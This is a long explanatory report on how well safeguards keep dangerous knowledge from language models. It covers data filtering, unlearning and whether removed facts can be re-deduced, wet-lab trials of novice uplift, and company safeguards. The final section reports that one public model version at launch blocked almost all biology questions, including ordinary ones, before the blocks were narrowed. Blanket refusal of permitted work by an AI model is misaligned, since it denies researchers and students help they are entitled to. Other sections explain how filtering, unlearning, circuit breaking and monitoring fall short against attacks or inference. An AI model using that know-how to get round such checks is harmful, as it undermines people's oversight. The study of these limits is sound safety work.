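Developers can apply differential privacy to trained models as well as to published statistics. During training, a model repeatedly adjusts its parameters to fit the records better. The developer limits how much any one record can contribute to each adjustment, then adds enough random noise to hide that contribution. The model still learns patterns shared by thousands of patients, but mostly does not learn details that occur in only one record.

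The formal promise compares two training sets, D and D′, that are the same except for one patient. A training method M is differentially private if, for every set S of possible outcomes,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection, and δ (delta) is a very small allowance for failure. If δ is ignored, access to the trained model can multiply an attacker's odds that a patient was in the training data by at most e^ε. An attacker who starts out 50% confident can become at most about 73% confident if ε is 1. If ε is 10, that confidence can rise above 99.99%, so the formula guarantees little protection, although real attacks usually achieve much less than it allows.

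At the same ε, a privacy guarantee for each record protects a patient less than a guarantee for all of that patient's records together. If a patient has ten heart tracings in the training data, each protected with an ε of 1, the combined ε for that patient may be 10. In the follow-up study, Knolle and colleagues found that protecting individual records reduced the effect of memory on later predictions but did not remove it, even at an ε of 1. Protecting whole patients almost eliminated the effect. In one collection of heart tracings, it still affected at most two later records at any setting, even with an ε of 1,000.

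Differential privacy can make models less accurate. Noise that hides one patient's contribution also blurs patterns found in only a few patients, so accuracy is likely to fall most for people with rare diseases. In the follow-up study, stronger protection made the models worse at diagnosis, although one of the researchers says in TUM's account that differential privacy does "not affect the model's calculations". The study probably exaggerates the loss, because the researchers protected whole patients by keeping only each patient's latest record. Limits on computing power also forced them to use small models, with about 2 million parameters. Other work cited in the *Nature* paper found that models can have strong protection and lose little accuracy. None of these experiments establishes how much accuracy a language model trained on clinical notes would lose.

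Differential privacy also protects patients less when their relatives are in the data. Its guarantee applies to each patient separately, but a parent and child may have similar records, so a model can learn about one from the other. It was also never meant to stop a model from inferring things about a patient from patterns that many patients share.

### Models built to forecast illness

Some models are designed to infer unrecorded illness. *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (Shmatko, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes Delphi-2M, which adapts the design of an early GPT language model to medical histories. It uses a person's past diagnoses, their age at each one, and their sex, body mass, smoking and drinking to estimate their future rates of death and of more than 1,000 diseases. It learned from 402,799 participants in UK Biobank, a large British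 health study. ETHOS and the model that Tonekaboni and colleagues tested also generate future records.

Delphi-2M's average AUROC was about 0.76 for a person's next diagnosis and 0.70 for diagnoses ten years ahead. It matched or beat established risk scores for heart disease, dementia and death, but a single blood test predicted diabetes better. For one person whose record had never mentioned pancreatic cancer, it estimated that a series of digestive diseases had raised the risk of that cancer 19-fold, shortly before doctors diagnosed it.

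Forecasts for individuals are still uncertain. Shmatko and colleagues had the model simulate people's health from the age of 60. In the first year, 17% of the diagnoses it predicted were correct, compared with 12–13% for predictions based on age and sex alone. An insurer who treated such a simulation as fact would usually be wrong about which illness a person would develop.

Delphi-2M also learned patterns that have nothing to do with disease. UK Biobank held hospital records for some participants and not for others. The model predicted a rate of blood poisoning eight times as high for people with any other hospital record as for people without one, partly because doctors usually record that condition in hospitals. The models that inferred from a few examples that Parisians program in Java made a similar mistake, but here a false inference could affect someone's medical care.

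The researchers also used Delphi-2M to generate artificial medical histories, which were no more similar to the training participants' histories than real histories from outside the training data were. This is encouraging, but an overall comparison could miss a few exposed individuals. A new model trained only on the artificial histories had an average AUROC of 0.74, so it could forecast illness almost as well as Delphi-2M. Artificial data may therefore protect the people who contributed records.

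The clearest evidence that Delphi-2M infers rather than remembers is its performance on the records of 1.93 million people in Danish registries, which researchers tested without training the model further. Its average score was 0.67, compared with 0.69 in a similar test on UK Biobank participants, most of whom had been in its training data. EU law would probably give a forecast about an identifiable Dane the same special protection as other inferred health facts. But refusing to contribute records to UK Biobank would not have prevented the model from making that forecast.

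## Whether dangerous knowledge left out of training can be worked out again

Delphi-2M could forecast illness in Danes without training on their records, because other people's records contain the same patterns. A developer who keeps dangerous documents out of a model's training data faces a similar problem, since much of the science behind a dangerous procedure also appears in textbooks and ordinary research papers. Experiments since 2025 show that such filtering can keep a model from learning a subject. Nobody appears to have published a direct test of whether a capable model could then infer the missing facts.

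### How developers choose what to remove

A modern training set has hundreds of millions of documents, so software has to sort them. *Deep Ignorance*, by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), gives the most detailed public account of this process. Most of the team work at the research group EleutherAI or the UK AI Security Institute. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. For some of the models, they first removed documents on topics relevant to biological weapons.

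The filter has two stages. A simple program first searches each document for terms from a list that a language model compiled from about 24,000 specialist papers. More than 91% of documents contain too few of these terms to be flagged, so they go straight into the training set. A classifier, a small model trained to sort documents into types, then selects which of the rest to drop. Building and running the filter increased the computation needed for training by 0.83%. A stricter version skips the classifier and drops every flagged document, about 8% of the total, including many harmless ones.

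In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic compared several kinds of filter for removing information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from training data. They had no labelled documents to test the filters on, so they had a Claude model write harmful and harmless examples. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, working from written rules, sorted these best, but it was too expensive to run on the whole training set. A much smaller model trained for the task did almost as well. But when the researchers used both in sequence, the model they trained on the filtered text showed slightly more knowledge of weapons than one trained on unfiltered text. They suspect that real documents differ too much from the artificial examples. A filter that sorts test documents well may therefore still fail, and the only way to find out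 is to train a model on the text it keeps.

Dropping whole documents is also crude. An article about hydroponic farming may mention salmonella once, and a long harmless document may contain one dangerous paragraph. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead. They worry that even small amounts of text left after filtering could matter, because GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up some French from short quotations in English web pages.

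Companies publish little about how they filter their own training data. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes OpenAI's statement that it filtered the training data of an open-weight model for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". Stella Biderman, one of O'Brien's co-authors, told the magazine that the big labs were "incredibly secretive" about such work.

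### How developers check that the knowledge is gone

Most researchers use a public multiple-choice test called WMDP, which covers weapons-related facts that its makers consider harmless in themselves. Each question has four answers, so guessing scores 25%. On the biology part, always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, so a model can score well above chance without knowing any biology.

O'Brien and colleagues made two harder versions of the test. In the first, they dropped every question that three other models could answer from the choices alone. In the second, they had the models rate each answer separately, so they could not compare the answers. They also gave the models MMLU, a general exam covering subjects from history to law.

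| Training data | Weapons-related biology, multiple choice | Same subject, answers rated separately | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Filtered with the list alone | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Filtered with the list and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% |

When the filtered models could not compare answers, they did no better than guessing. On ordinary multiple choice they stayed about ten points above chance, and some of that margin may come from cues in the questions. In another experiment, O'Brien and colleagues added false versions of the dangerous papers to the training text. Scores on the test often rose, even though false statements should not teach a model true facts. The researchers think familiarity with the vocabulary helped the models guess.

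Anthropic's filter had a smaller effect. Chen and colleagues report that it cut a model's score on the weapons questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. They call this a 33% reduction because the model had scored 8.7 points above guessing and lost 2.9 of them. Scores for prose, code and general knowledge did not fall significantly. A stricter threshold would have lowered the weapons score further, but it would also have harmed performance in chemistry and biology more.

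Small models know too little about weapons to be usefully tested on them, so Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on text without medical content. The largest scored close to chance on two medical exams and slightly lower than normal on biology, and the models' scores in other subjects did not noticeably change. One model answered a health question by describing bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Removing medical tokens left the largest model only as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Removing whole documents instead left it as good as an unfiltered model trained with about one-thirtieth.

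The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that filtering training data seems more effective for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours, and that researchers do not yet fully understand how training data produces a model's abilities. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering suits precise scientific facts, which a model can learn only from a few documents, but not tendencies such as writing insults, which a model can pick up almost anywhere. Filtering may also be less suited to facts that a model can deduce from many ordinary documents.

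### When the prompt supplies the missing facts

Filtering the training data does not stop a model from using information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues, with Claude's help, wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of specialist biology papers. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. An agent that can search the web could find such an abstract itself.

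The researchers point out that if a search tool can find the answer, a person could also find it without a model. That is a fair reply when one passage states the answer, as in their test, which measured reading and did not require the models to combine sources. The reply is weaker when someone has to connect several passages, as Swanson did, because the model then makes the connection as well as finding the passages.

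Another safeguard, called circuit breaking, changes a trained model so that dangerous text disrupts its internal processing. Models with this safeguard often failed the questions even when the prompt contained the answer. Circuit breaking complemented filtering, but no combination that O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood every attack. They recommend using several safeguards together.

According to Rathi and Radford, a model that never learned a subject and must get its facts from elsewhere has to write out much more reasoning to deal with it, which gives a monitoring system more to detect. This helps only if a company runs the model and the model cannot do the same reasoning without writing it out.

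### Ann, Beth and Carl

Retraining a large model from scratch is expensive, so developers may instead try unlearning, which changes a trained model so that it no longer shows certain knowledge. Research on unlearning has produced the clearest evidence on whether models can deduce missing knowledge, most of it from facts about families, real places and fictional characters.

Suppose a model knows three facts:

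- Ann is Carl's grandmother.
- Ann is Beth's mother.
- Beth is Carl's mother.

Suppose a language model stores three facts: Ann is Carl's grandmother, Ann is Beth's mother, and Beth is Carl's mother. If a developer removes the first, the model no longer outputs it when asked directly, but anyone who gets the other two from the model can deduce it. To prevent this, the developer must also remove at least one of the other two. Either will do here. But if the model also stores the fact that Beth is Ann's daughter, removing "Ann is Beth's mother" is not enough, because the daughter fact implies it. Removing "Beth is Carl's mother" would then be simpler, because it takes one deletion instead of two.

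Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, called this stricter goal "deep unlearning". Let K be the facts a model knows, U the facts that a method removes and R a set of rules for deducing facts from other facts. Write Ω(K ∖ U, R) for everything that the remaining facts imply. The method has deeply unlearned a fact k if

k ∉ Ω(K ∖ U, R).

The researchers used two scores, recall and accuracy. Recall is the share of the necessary removals that the method made. If several sets of removals would work, the researchers used the set that the method came closest to completing. Accuracy is the share of the other facts that the method left alone. Suppose the model has learned ten facts, including the original three about Ann, Beth and Carl. A method that removes only the grandmother fact makes one of the two necessary removals, so its recall is 50%.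 If it also removes one of the mother facts and two unrelated facts, its recall is 100%, but it has kept six of the other eight facts, so its accuracy is 75%.

Wu and colleagues invented 100 people with 400 family relationships and wrote 48 rules connecting the relationships. They taught these facts to four models with 1.3 billion to 8 billion parameters, then tried four unlearning methods on 55 of the facts, one at a time. The best method could remove the chosen fact alone with little damage. But preventing a model from deducing that fact again could require removing more than ten facts, and no method that attempted this reached 80% on both recall and retention of the other facts. The closest reached 75% recall while keeping at least 80% of the other facts.

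A fifth of a model's knowledge is a lot to lose in order to hide one relationship. But this result is from 2024 and comes from small, old models, and the unlearning methods generally worked better on the larger models tested.

### Real facts and newer models

Clues about the real world are usually less certain than family rules. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Wei, Niu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that has unlearned that Mount Fuji is a volcano but retains the facts that Mount Fuji has a crater at its summit and that volcanic activity forms craters. Meteorites also form craters, so these facts do not prove that Mount Fuji is a volcano, but a crater on top of a mountain makes it very likely.

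In one study, researchers tested two models, with 7 billion and 8 billion parameters, on 200 facts that each model had already learned, taken from a large database built partly from Wikipedia. After unlearning, they asked each model about related facts, up to three steps away from the removed fact, and collected the ones it retained. A stronger OpenAI model then rated how strongly each collection implied the removed fact. Three doctoral students also rated 50 of the collections, and their ratings correlated strongly with the OpenAI model's.

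Unlearning looked less successful when the evaluation took related facts into account. It was scored from 0, meaning that nothing has changed, to 1, meaning that the removed fact is no longer recoverable. In most cases the score fell by at least 20%, and in more than half by over 30%. Some of these falls were between very small scores, such as from 0.027 to 0.007, where the method had barely worked in the first place. More informative cases include one method's fall from 0.715 to 0.516.

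A year later, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, tried to remove the supporting facts as well. They used two much larger open models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B-Base, and facts from the Harry Potter novels. For example, a model that has unlearned that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings may still retain the supporting fact that they have the same parents. For each model, the researchers chose the 100 facts with the most supporting chains, so these facts were unusually easy to deduce.

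A chain of facts is useless if one link is missing, so they scored each chain by its weakest link. If c is the model's confidence in the least certain fact in a chain, the score is

1 − c(after) / c(before),

or 1 if the model now gets any fact in the chain wrong. A fall in confidence from 90% to 45% therefore scores 0.5. To measure the damage, they also asked about 30 facts close to each removed fact that did not support it.

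Removing every supporting fact the researchers could find protected the secrets but often ruined the surrounding knowledge. They therefore also tried a minimum cut, a standard method from network theory that breaks every route between two points while minimizing the total weight of what is removed. Each fact's weight was the model's confidence in it. The table shows the results of one unlearning method on Gemma.

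| What the researchers removed | Score for blocking the chains | Nearby answers that stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| The chosen facts only | 0.387 | 92.6% |
| Those and all supporting facts found | 0.999 | 19.6% |
| Those and a minimum cut | 0.583 | 84.4% |

With the same method, the minimum cut worked much better on Qwen, scoring 0.883 and leaving 89.1% of nearby answers unchanged. Averaged over five unlearning methods on Qwen, the score fell from 0.99 for 50 secret facts to 0.73 for 200. Wang and colleagues think their search missed more of the supporting chains for the additional facts.

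Gemma's MMLU score barely changed in any of the three cases in the table. It was 76.2% after the researchers removed only the chosen facts and 74.8% after they removed everything that supported them, even though most nearby answers had changed in the latter case. A model can therefore lose much of its knowledge of one subject with little effect on its general exam score, which is a reason for caution about the reassuring MMLU scores in research on filtering.

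### From family trees to real science

None of these three studies required the altered model to work out the missing fact. Wu and colleagues applied fixed rules to the facts that remained, Wei and colleagues asked a stronger model to judge them, and Wang and colleagues measured confidence in each link. The results show that the facts needed to infer the missing one remain, but not whether a model would combine them. For Ann, Beth and Carl, there is little doubt that a current model could. When Claude Opus 4.5 could write out its reasoning, it answered almost all of Greenblatt's questions that required linking several facts.

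Missing scientific knowledge is harder to work out than missing family relationships. A mother's mother is always a grandmother, but a chemical or biological process may depend on quantities, conditions and exceptions that can't be derived from general principles. Someone reconstructing a procedure would also have to know that something was missing, whereas each unlearning experiment started from a known target.

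The tests of filtering have the opposite weakness. A low score on a multiple-choice exam shows that a model does not readily produce the right facts, but a more capable model with time to reason and a good grasp of the underlying science might still derive them. O'Brien's models answered fewer than half of the MMLU questions correctly, so they were unlikely to manage that kind of reasoning even before filtering.

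Rathi and Radford found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened as models grew. This is some evidence that larger models can't easily deduce what a filter removed, because easy deduction should have narrowed the gap. But their largest model had only 1.8 billion parameters, and they mostly measured how well the models predicted text. They warn that the trend could reverse in much larger models, which might learn a dangerous skill from a few documents that slipped through the filter or from a few examples found by searching.

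A study of protein language models gives a rough idea of how much omitted knowledge a model can recover from related material. These models learn from the amino acid sequences of proteins, much as ordinary language models learn from words. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, some of them without any proteins labelled as viral, and tested how well they predicted the effects of mutations.

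Larger models made better predictions. On viral proteins, the filtered models gained 36% as much from the increase in size as the unfiltered ones, with a plausible range of 13% to 60%. On other proteins, they gained 99% as much. So the filtered models improved on a subject their makers had tried to leave out, presumably because viral proteins share features with other proteins. Some proteins left in the training data were close relatives of the viral ones, which may explain part of the gain. The models were also making statistical predictions, not reasoning step by step to a dangerous fact.

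Filtering worsened predictions mainly for one family of viruses and made almost no difference for some others. The protection also did not hold up against someone able to modify the model. Maiwald and colleagues call filtering "moderately effective", which seems right for this kind of model. Leaving data out of training therefore does not guarantee that a model will lack the knowledge.

A direct test would be to train a large model that reasons well without some harmless branch of science, then see whether it could work out that branch's findings from the rest. The medical filter could be used for this, but only with a far larger and more expensive model than Rathi and Radford could train. Treutlein and colleagues showed that a model can use scattered distances to identify a city whose name was withheld, but their hidden facts were simple and the clues were plentiful. It is still unknown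 whether filtered models could do the same with real science.

### The cost to biology and medicine

If models can easily deduce the missing knowledge, removing more text to prevent this would also remove background knowledge that students, doctors and vaccine researchers need. Chen and colleagues found that an overly aggressive filter mainly weakened models in ordinary chemistry and biology. When Rathi and Radford set their filter to remove a larger share of the text, the models became worse at everything, though large enough models could recover some of the lost general ability from the remaining text.

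The experiment with medicine shows that removing a broad subject from training also removes useful knowledge. A model that scores near chance on medical exams may be safer in some respects, but it can't help a patient with a question about a drug. In protein models, filtering weakens predictions that could also help scientists anticipate how a virus will change and design vaccines against it. The models' developers may reasonably accept that loss, even though it affects people who were never a threat.

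More careful selection removes less harmless material. O'Brien and colleagues added a classifier to the word list and kept many harmless documents that the list alone would have dropped. Filtering by token can keep most of an article. A minimum cut goes further and, similar to Quist's keystone principle, targets the few pieces without which nobody can assemble the secret. To find those pieces in real science, somebody would have to map the routes to a dangerous conclusion. The map would itself be dangerous, and it would be incomplete if a model could find a route that the mapmakers had missed.

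Developers could also decide who gets the knowledge. Rathi and Radford suggest giving the public a filtered model and trusted users a complete one, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest letting trusted users' models consult a restricted database. Most people would lose little, because few ask about advanced virology. Scientists who need the knowledge would have to prove who they are, which would probably be hardest for students and for researchers outside well-known institutions. Neither arrangement works for a complete model that anyone can download.

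## Whether models supply missing know-how for hazardous laboratory work

A language model can supply only information about a dangerous procedure, even if that information is complete. Somebody still has to do the laboratory work, and people who study biological weapons disagree about how much a model helps with it.

Some people think a model can fill the gaps in published accounts of experiments. Scientists seldom write down every small decision that made an experiment work, so a reader who follows a paper exactly may still fail. Some of the missing details may appear in student theses, equipment manuals or forum threads about failed experiments. A model could combine these details with the paper to give a fuller account than any single document. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice non-profit, Richard Moulange argued that AI is eroding the protection that missing know-how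 used to provide.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence researcher at George Mason University, is a leading critic of this view. In *Barriers to bioweapons* (2012), she drew on the history of weapons programmes, including the American and Soviet ones, to argue that gathering the right information and expertise does not guarantee success.

### Skill that nobody has written down

In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes two Soviet weapons that scientists designed at a Russian institute and sent to other sites for production. Those sites received samples and extensive written instructions, but their staff could not make the weapons until the designers came to help. At one site, in Kazakhstan, production took five years. The staff filled the gaps in their knowledge by working alongside the designers, but they needed three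 further years of experiments to adapt the procedure to the site's equipment and conditions.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that tacit knowledge takes several forms, and that people who expect AI to replace it usually think of only one, the practical tips an expert could write down if asked. Some skills are so habitual that the expert doesn't know they matter. Others belong to a team and disappear when it breaks up, or depend on how an organization arranges its work. A novice also can't tell when a model's advice is wrong. Making an agent is only an early stage of making a weapon, and each later stage requires different skills, so a tool that helps with the early work may change the overall risk very little.

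The Soviet cases are good evidence that trained people can fail even with detailed instructions. They are weaker evidence about AI, because a model, unlike a written protocol, can answer questions and suggest what went wrong from a photograph of a failed experiment. Both cases were also state programmes producing weapons in dedicated facilities, a much larger undertaking than most people worried about lone attackers have in mind.

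Some know-how is missing from documents only because nobody thought it worth recording, and a model might infer it from other sources. But some skills are hard to convey in words, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy.

Lack of skill may not be what prevents most biological attacks. According to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, the US alone produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biological and biomedical sciences a year, yet biological attacks are extremely rare. Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, told the publication that having the skills "doesn't necessarily translate to wanting to use a bioweapon". This is reassuring about trained biologists, but less so about people who want to cause harm and lack the training, whom a model might help most.

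### Physicists working from public documents

The Nth Country Experiment is the best-known test of what experts can infer from public sources. In 1964 the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons for the US government, asked two physicists who had recently finished their PhDs to design a nuclear weapon without classified information. A third joined in 1965, and one of the original two left the following year. The experiment got its name because officials wanted to know how easily another country could get nuclear weapons.

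According to documents published by the National Security Archive (2025), the physicists could communicate with the committee overseeing them only in writing, so that facial expressions would not reveal whether they were on the right track. They expected the work to take a year, but it took about three. One of them later recalled a supervisor saying that the design would have worked.

This is strong evidence that capable people can work out a secret the government has kept out of public documents. Officials treated the design as classified from the moment it existed, under the rule they later used against *The Progressive*.

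The experiment doesn't show what novices can do, with or without a model. The three men ranked in the top quarter of American physics PhDs, and the supervisor suggested that not just any three physicists could have succeeded. They could use the laboratory's computers, and they knew from the start that a bomb was possible, unlike the scientists who built the first one.

They also never built anything. The project's report estimated that the plants needed to produce the weapon's fuel would cost about $60 million to build and about $10 million a year to run, with a staff of several hundred. A language model might now do much of the physicists' reading and calculation, but it could not replace those plants. Biology may need less equipment, but a design on paper is also weaker evidence that the work will succeed, because living things often behave differently from one laboratory to the next.

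### Tests of practical knowledge

Researchers first used written questions to measure how well models could help with laboratory work. The Virology Capabilities Test, published in 2025, covers laboratory methods and what to do when an experiment goes wrong, and leaves out explicitly hazardous material. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a version with 279 questions, 172 of which require interpreting an image. Human experts scored 21.1% on the text-only questions.

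In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a group that tests AI models. Since experts get only about a fifth of the text questions right, a model can beat nearly all of them and still give many wrong answers. A novice may waste a week on a wrong answer that an expert might have noticed before acting on it.

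The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on its own unpublished questions. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers models released up to that October. On the open-ended biology questions, people with PhDs or similar experience scored 38%, and the best model scored about 60% higher, or roughly 61%. On the biology troubleshooting questions, experts scored 44%, and the best models scored almost 90% higher, or about 83%. Language models marked the troubleshooting answers, and AISI says checking the quality of such marking remains a major focus of its work.

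AISI also compared how well people without scientific training wrote laboratory protocols, which are step-by-step instructions for an experiment. Those with a model had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible protocol as those with only the internet, with a plausible range of 2.8 to 7.9. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, about 54% of the model group would have. AISI tested some of the protocols in a laboratory to check that its scoring matched what worked.

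*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison, on eight sets of written biology tasks. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Experts with only the internet were also scored on four of the sets, and the novices with models beat them on three. But the models often did better alone than when a novice was using them, so the novices were not getting all the help the models could give.

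### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

None of these tests required anyone to handle laboratory equipment. The largest public study that did is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of experience in the relevant laboratory methods. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in.

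The researchers randomly assigned participants to two groups, both with internet access. One group had AI tools blocked, while the other could use the latest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, with GPT-5 added in the last few weeks. These models ran without the software that companies normally use to block help with dangerous biology. Everyone received four hours of training in using language models, but no laboratory instruction beyond safety. Participants had to find their own methods and choose supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group they came from.

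| Outcome | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Completed the easiest core task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed the easiest core task, among people who attended at least 35 of 39 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

Models made no detectable difference on the main measure, shown in the first row. But there were only nine successes, so the result is compatible with models cutting the success rate by three-quarters or raising it 2.6-fold. The difference in the second row narrowly missed statistical significance, and the difference in the third row was significant. People with models also finished the task in the third row about six days sooner.

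Hong and colleagues then combined the results from all five tasks and estimated that a model makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to complete a typical task of this kind. The plausible range runs from 0.74, which would mean that models make completion less likely, to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned one. People with models got further on average. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of these, the share of people who reached the step was larger in the model group.

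Both groups did worse than almost anyone had expected. The researchers had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to complete the core tasks. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed virologists, biosecurity experts and people with strong forecasting records, who forecast 12% and 27% respectively for the two groups. Because so few participants succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent virologists in eight weeks, but it can't rule out that they doubled a very small chance of success.

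The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, helped fund the trial. Its members include the companies whose models the trial tested. The forum had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the trial's design, and the researchers registered their main measure before participants began work.

Other laboratory evidence is thin. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory with ten novices, some of whom had ChatGPT. Ten people are too few to estimate an effect precisely. AISI says that in its internal studies, novices with a model succeeded at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who consulted it more were more likely to succeed, but it hasn't published the numbers. More determined people may both ask more questions and succeed more often, so this doesn't show that the model caused the success.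 Hong and colleagues found no clear link between how much people used the models and whether they completed the easiest core task.

### How high scores can produce little uplift

Suppose a task requires someone both to choose the right method and to carry it out correctly. A novice has a 50% chance of choosing the right method and a 10% chance of then carrying it out correctly, so about 5% of novices succeed. If a model raises the first chance to 90% but doesn't change the second, about 9% succeed. The model has removed most of the errors in choosing a method, yet a group of 77 people would have only about seven successes instead of four. A trial the size of Active Site's could easily miss that difference, even though the model would score very well on a written test.

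Experts write most test questions and know which details to include, whereas a novice at a laboratory bench has to notice what matters, describe it and recognise a bad answer. Two-fifths of the participants with access to models never uploaded a picture to one. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because videos show how to hold and move things. Between the second week and the eighth, participants with access to models became less confident in them, while those without became more convinced that a model would have helped.

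The trial also complicates the argument about tacit knowledge. The core task that proved easiest depends on clean handling and a trained eye, which students traditionally learn from a mentor. Hong and colleagues had expected it to be difficult for that reason, but more than half of the internet group managed it alone. Models also seemed to help most with this task. They helped less with a task that depended more on analysing genetic sequences and choosing the right components. People with models submitted their first requests for supplies sooner, but the models often got the analysis and components wrong, so these people were no more likely to request the right supplies.

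That weakness may not last, because it was an error of knowledge. Newer models are better at analysing biological data, and Hong and colleagues point to specialised systems that make fewer such errors. They warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case. The trial did not cover obtaining supplies or setting up a laboratory, did not require participants to combine the tasks into one continuous project, and tested models that their makers have since replaced several times. If the hands-on barrier is lower than experts assumed and models now make fewer design mistakes, repeating the trial with late-2026 models could show a noticeably larger effect. No comparable trial of those models appears to have been published.

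### Explaining a method or completing one

Helping a novice with a published method is different from working out a step that nobody has published. When a model explains a standard technique in plain language, it may be recalling a textbook, which could be very useful to a novice without any new inference. If it connects two papers to supply a missing step, it is inferring something new, as Swanson did with fish oil.

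The novice trial mostly measured help with published methods. Both groups could find versions of these methods online, so the models' advantage, if any, lay in finding, explaining and adapting them. Troubleshooting questions require more inference because the cause of a failure may not appear in any document, though the model may have memorized well-known explanations for common failures. AISI keeps the details of its high-risk tasks secret to prevent misuse, so outsiders can't check how many of its questions require inference.

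One of AISI's tests came closer to measuring whether models can assemble a whole from scattered parts. Agents had to find the pieces of a genetic design in online databases and put them together. By late 2025 they could find pieces that their instructions did not name, but they still struggled to complete the design, for example because they put pieces in the wrong order. The order of steps is the kind of relationship that a developer might hope to protect by withholding it. But in this test the agents had trouble carrying out the assembly, and nobody had deliberately removed the answer from the public record.

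None of these studies therefore measures whether a model can supply know-how that no document contains. As with the filtering experiments, people on both sides are relying partly on evidence about other questions. To test for this ability, researchers could take a harmless procedure with an unpublished step, give a model everything except that step, and have someone try its suggestion in the laboratory. They would need several procedures, since one success might be a lucky guess.

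### When companies added stronger safeguards

Anthropic activated a stricter set of protections, called AI Safety Level 3, when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Improved test results meant the company could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic called the decision precautionary.

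In July 2025 OpenAI decided to treat ChatGPT agent as having "High capability" in biology and chemistry and turned on the safeguards for that level, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. It did the same for GPT-5's reasoning model in August. That month Google said Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached an early-warning threshold for such help, which is a weaker finding than concluding that the model can provide it. Google also added protections as a precaution.

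Anthropic went further in September 2026. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 concluded that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also concluded, "with some uncertainty", that the model could not yet replace the rare experts needed to develop a new kind of weapon. Developing a new weapon would require much more inference because there are no published methods to follow, whereas helping someone make a known one mainly involves recalling, explaining and applying existing knowledge.

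The finding about known weapons is compatible with the novice trial. Mythos 5.1 is more than a year newer than most of the models in the trial, and a model can give people meaningful help that still leaves them well short of success. The finding is also a company's judgment of its own product, based on a mixture of tests, whereas the trial counted people who completed a task. In an outside review of that judgment, MCNAIR noted that the newest automated test it knew of for the higher level dated from May 2026. Tests can fall behind the models they assess within months.

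OpenAI's most serious rating for a recent model is for cybersecurity rather than laboratory work. In September 2026, the company announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level in that category, the level above High (OpenAI, 2026). The need for tacit knowledge offers little protection against cyberattacks, because an agent with access to a computer can carry out the work itself.

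These safeguards mostly control access to what a model knows, whereas filtering tries to keep the knowledge out of the model. Classifiers check conversations for dangerous subjects and can stop an answer. Anthropic now releases the same underlying model as Fable, for the public, and as Mythos, which has fewer restrictions, for approved users. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026), when the safeguards on Fable 5 detected certain subjects, an older and less capable model answered instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but much more often for biologists. Anthropic says it blocked almost all biology questions when it launched Fable 5 because people with harmful aims can make dangerous work look like ordinary research.

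The Next Web's *'Access versus catastrophe'* quotes one observer's joke that Fable 5 "still refuses to answer how babies are made". In August, Anthropic narrowed the rules and cut biology blocks by about 85%. It kept the two forms in its November release, announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Biomedical researchers can apply for Mythos through a verification programme.

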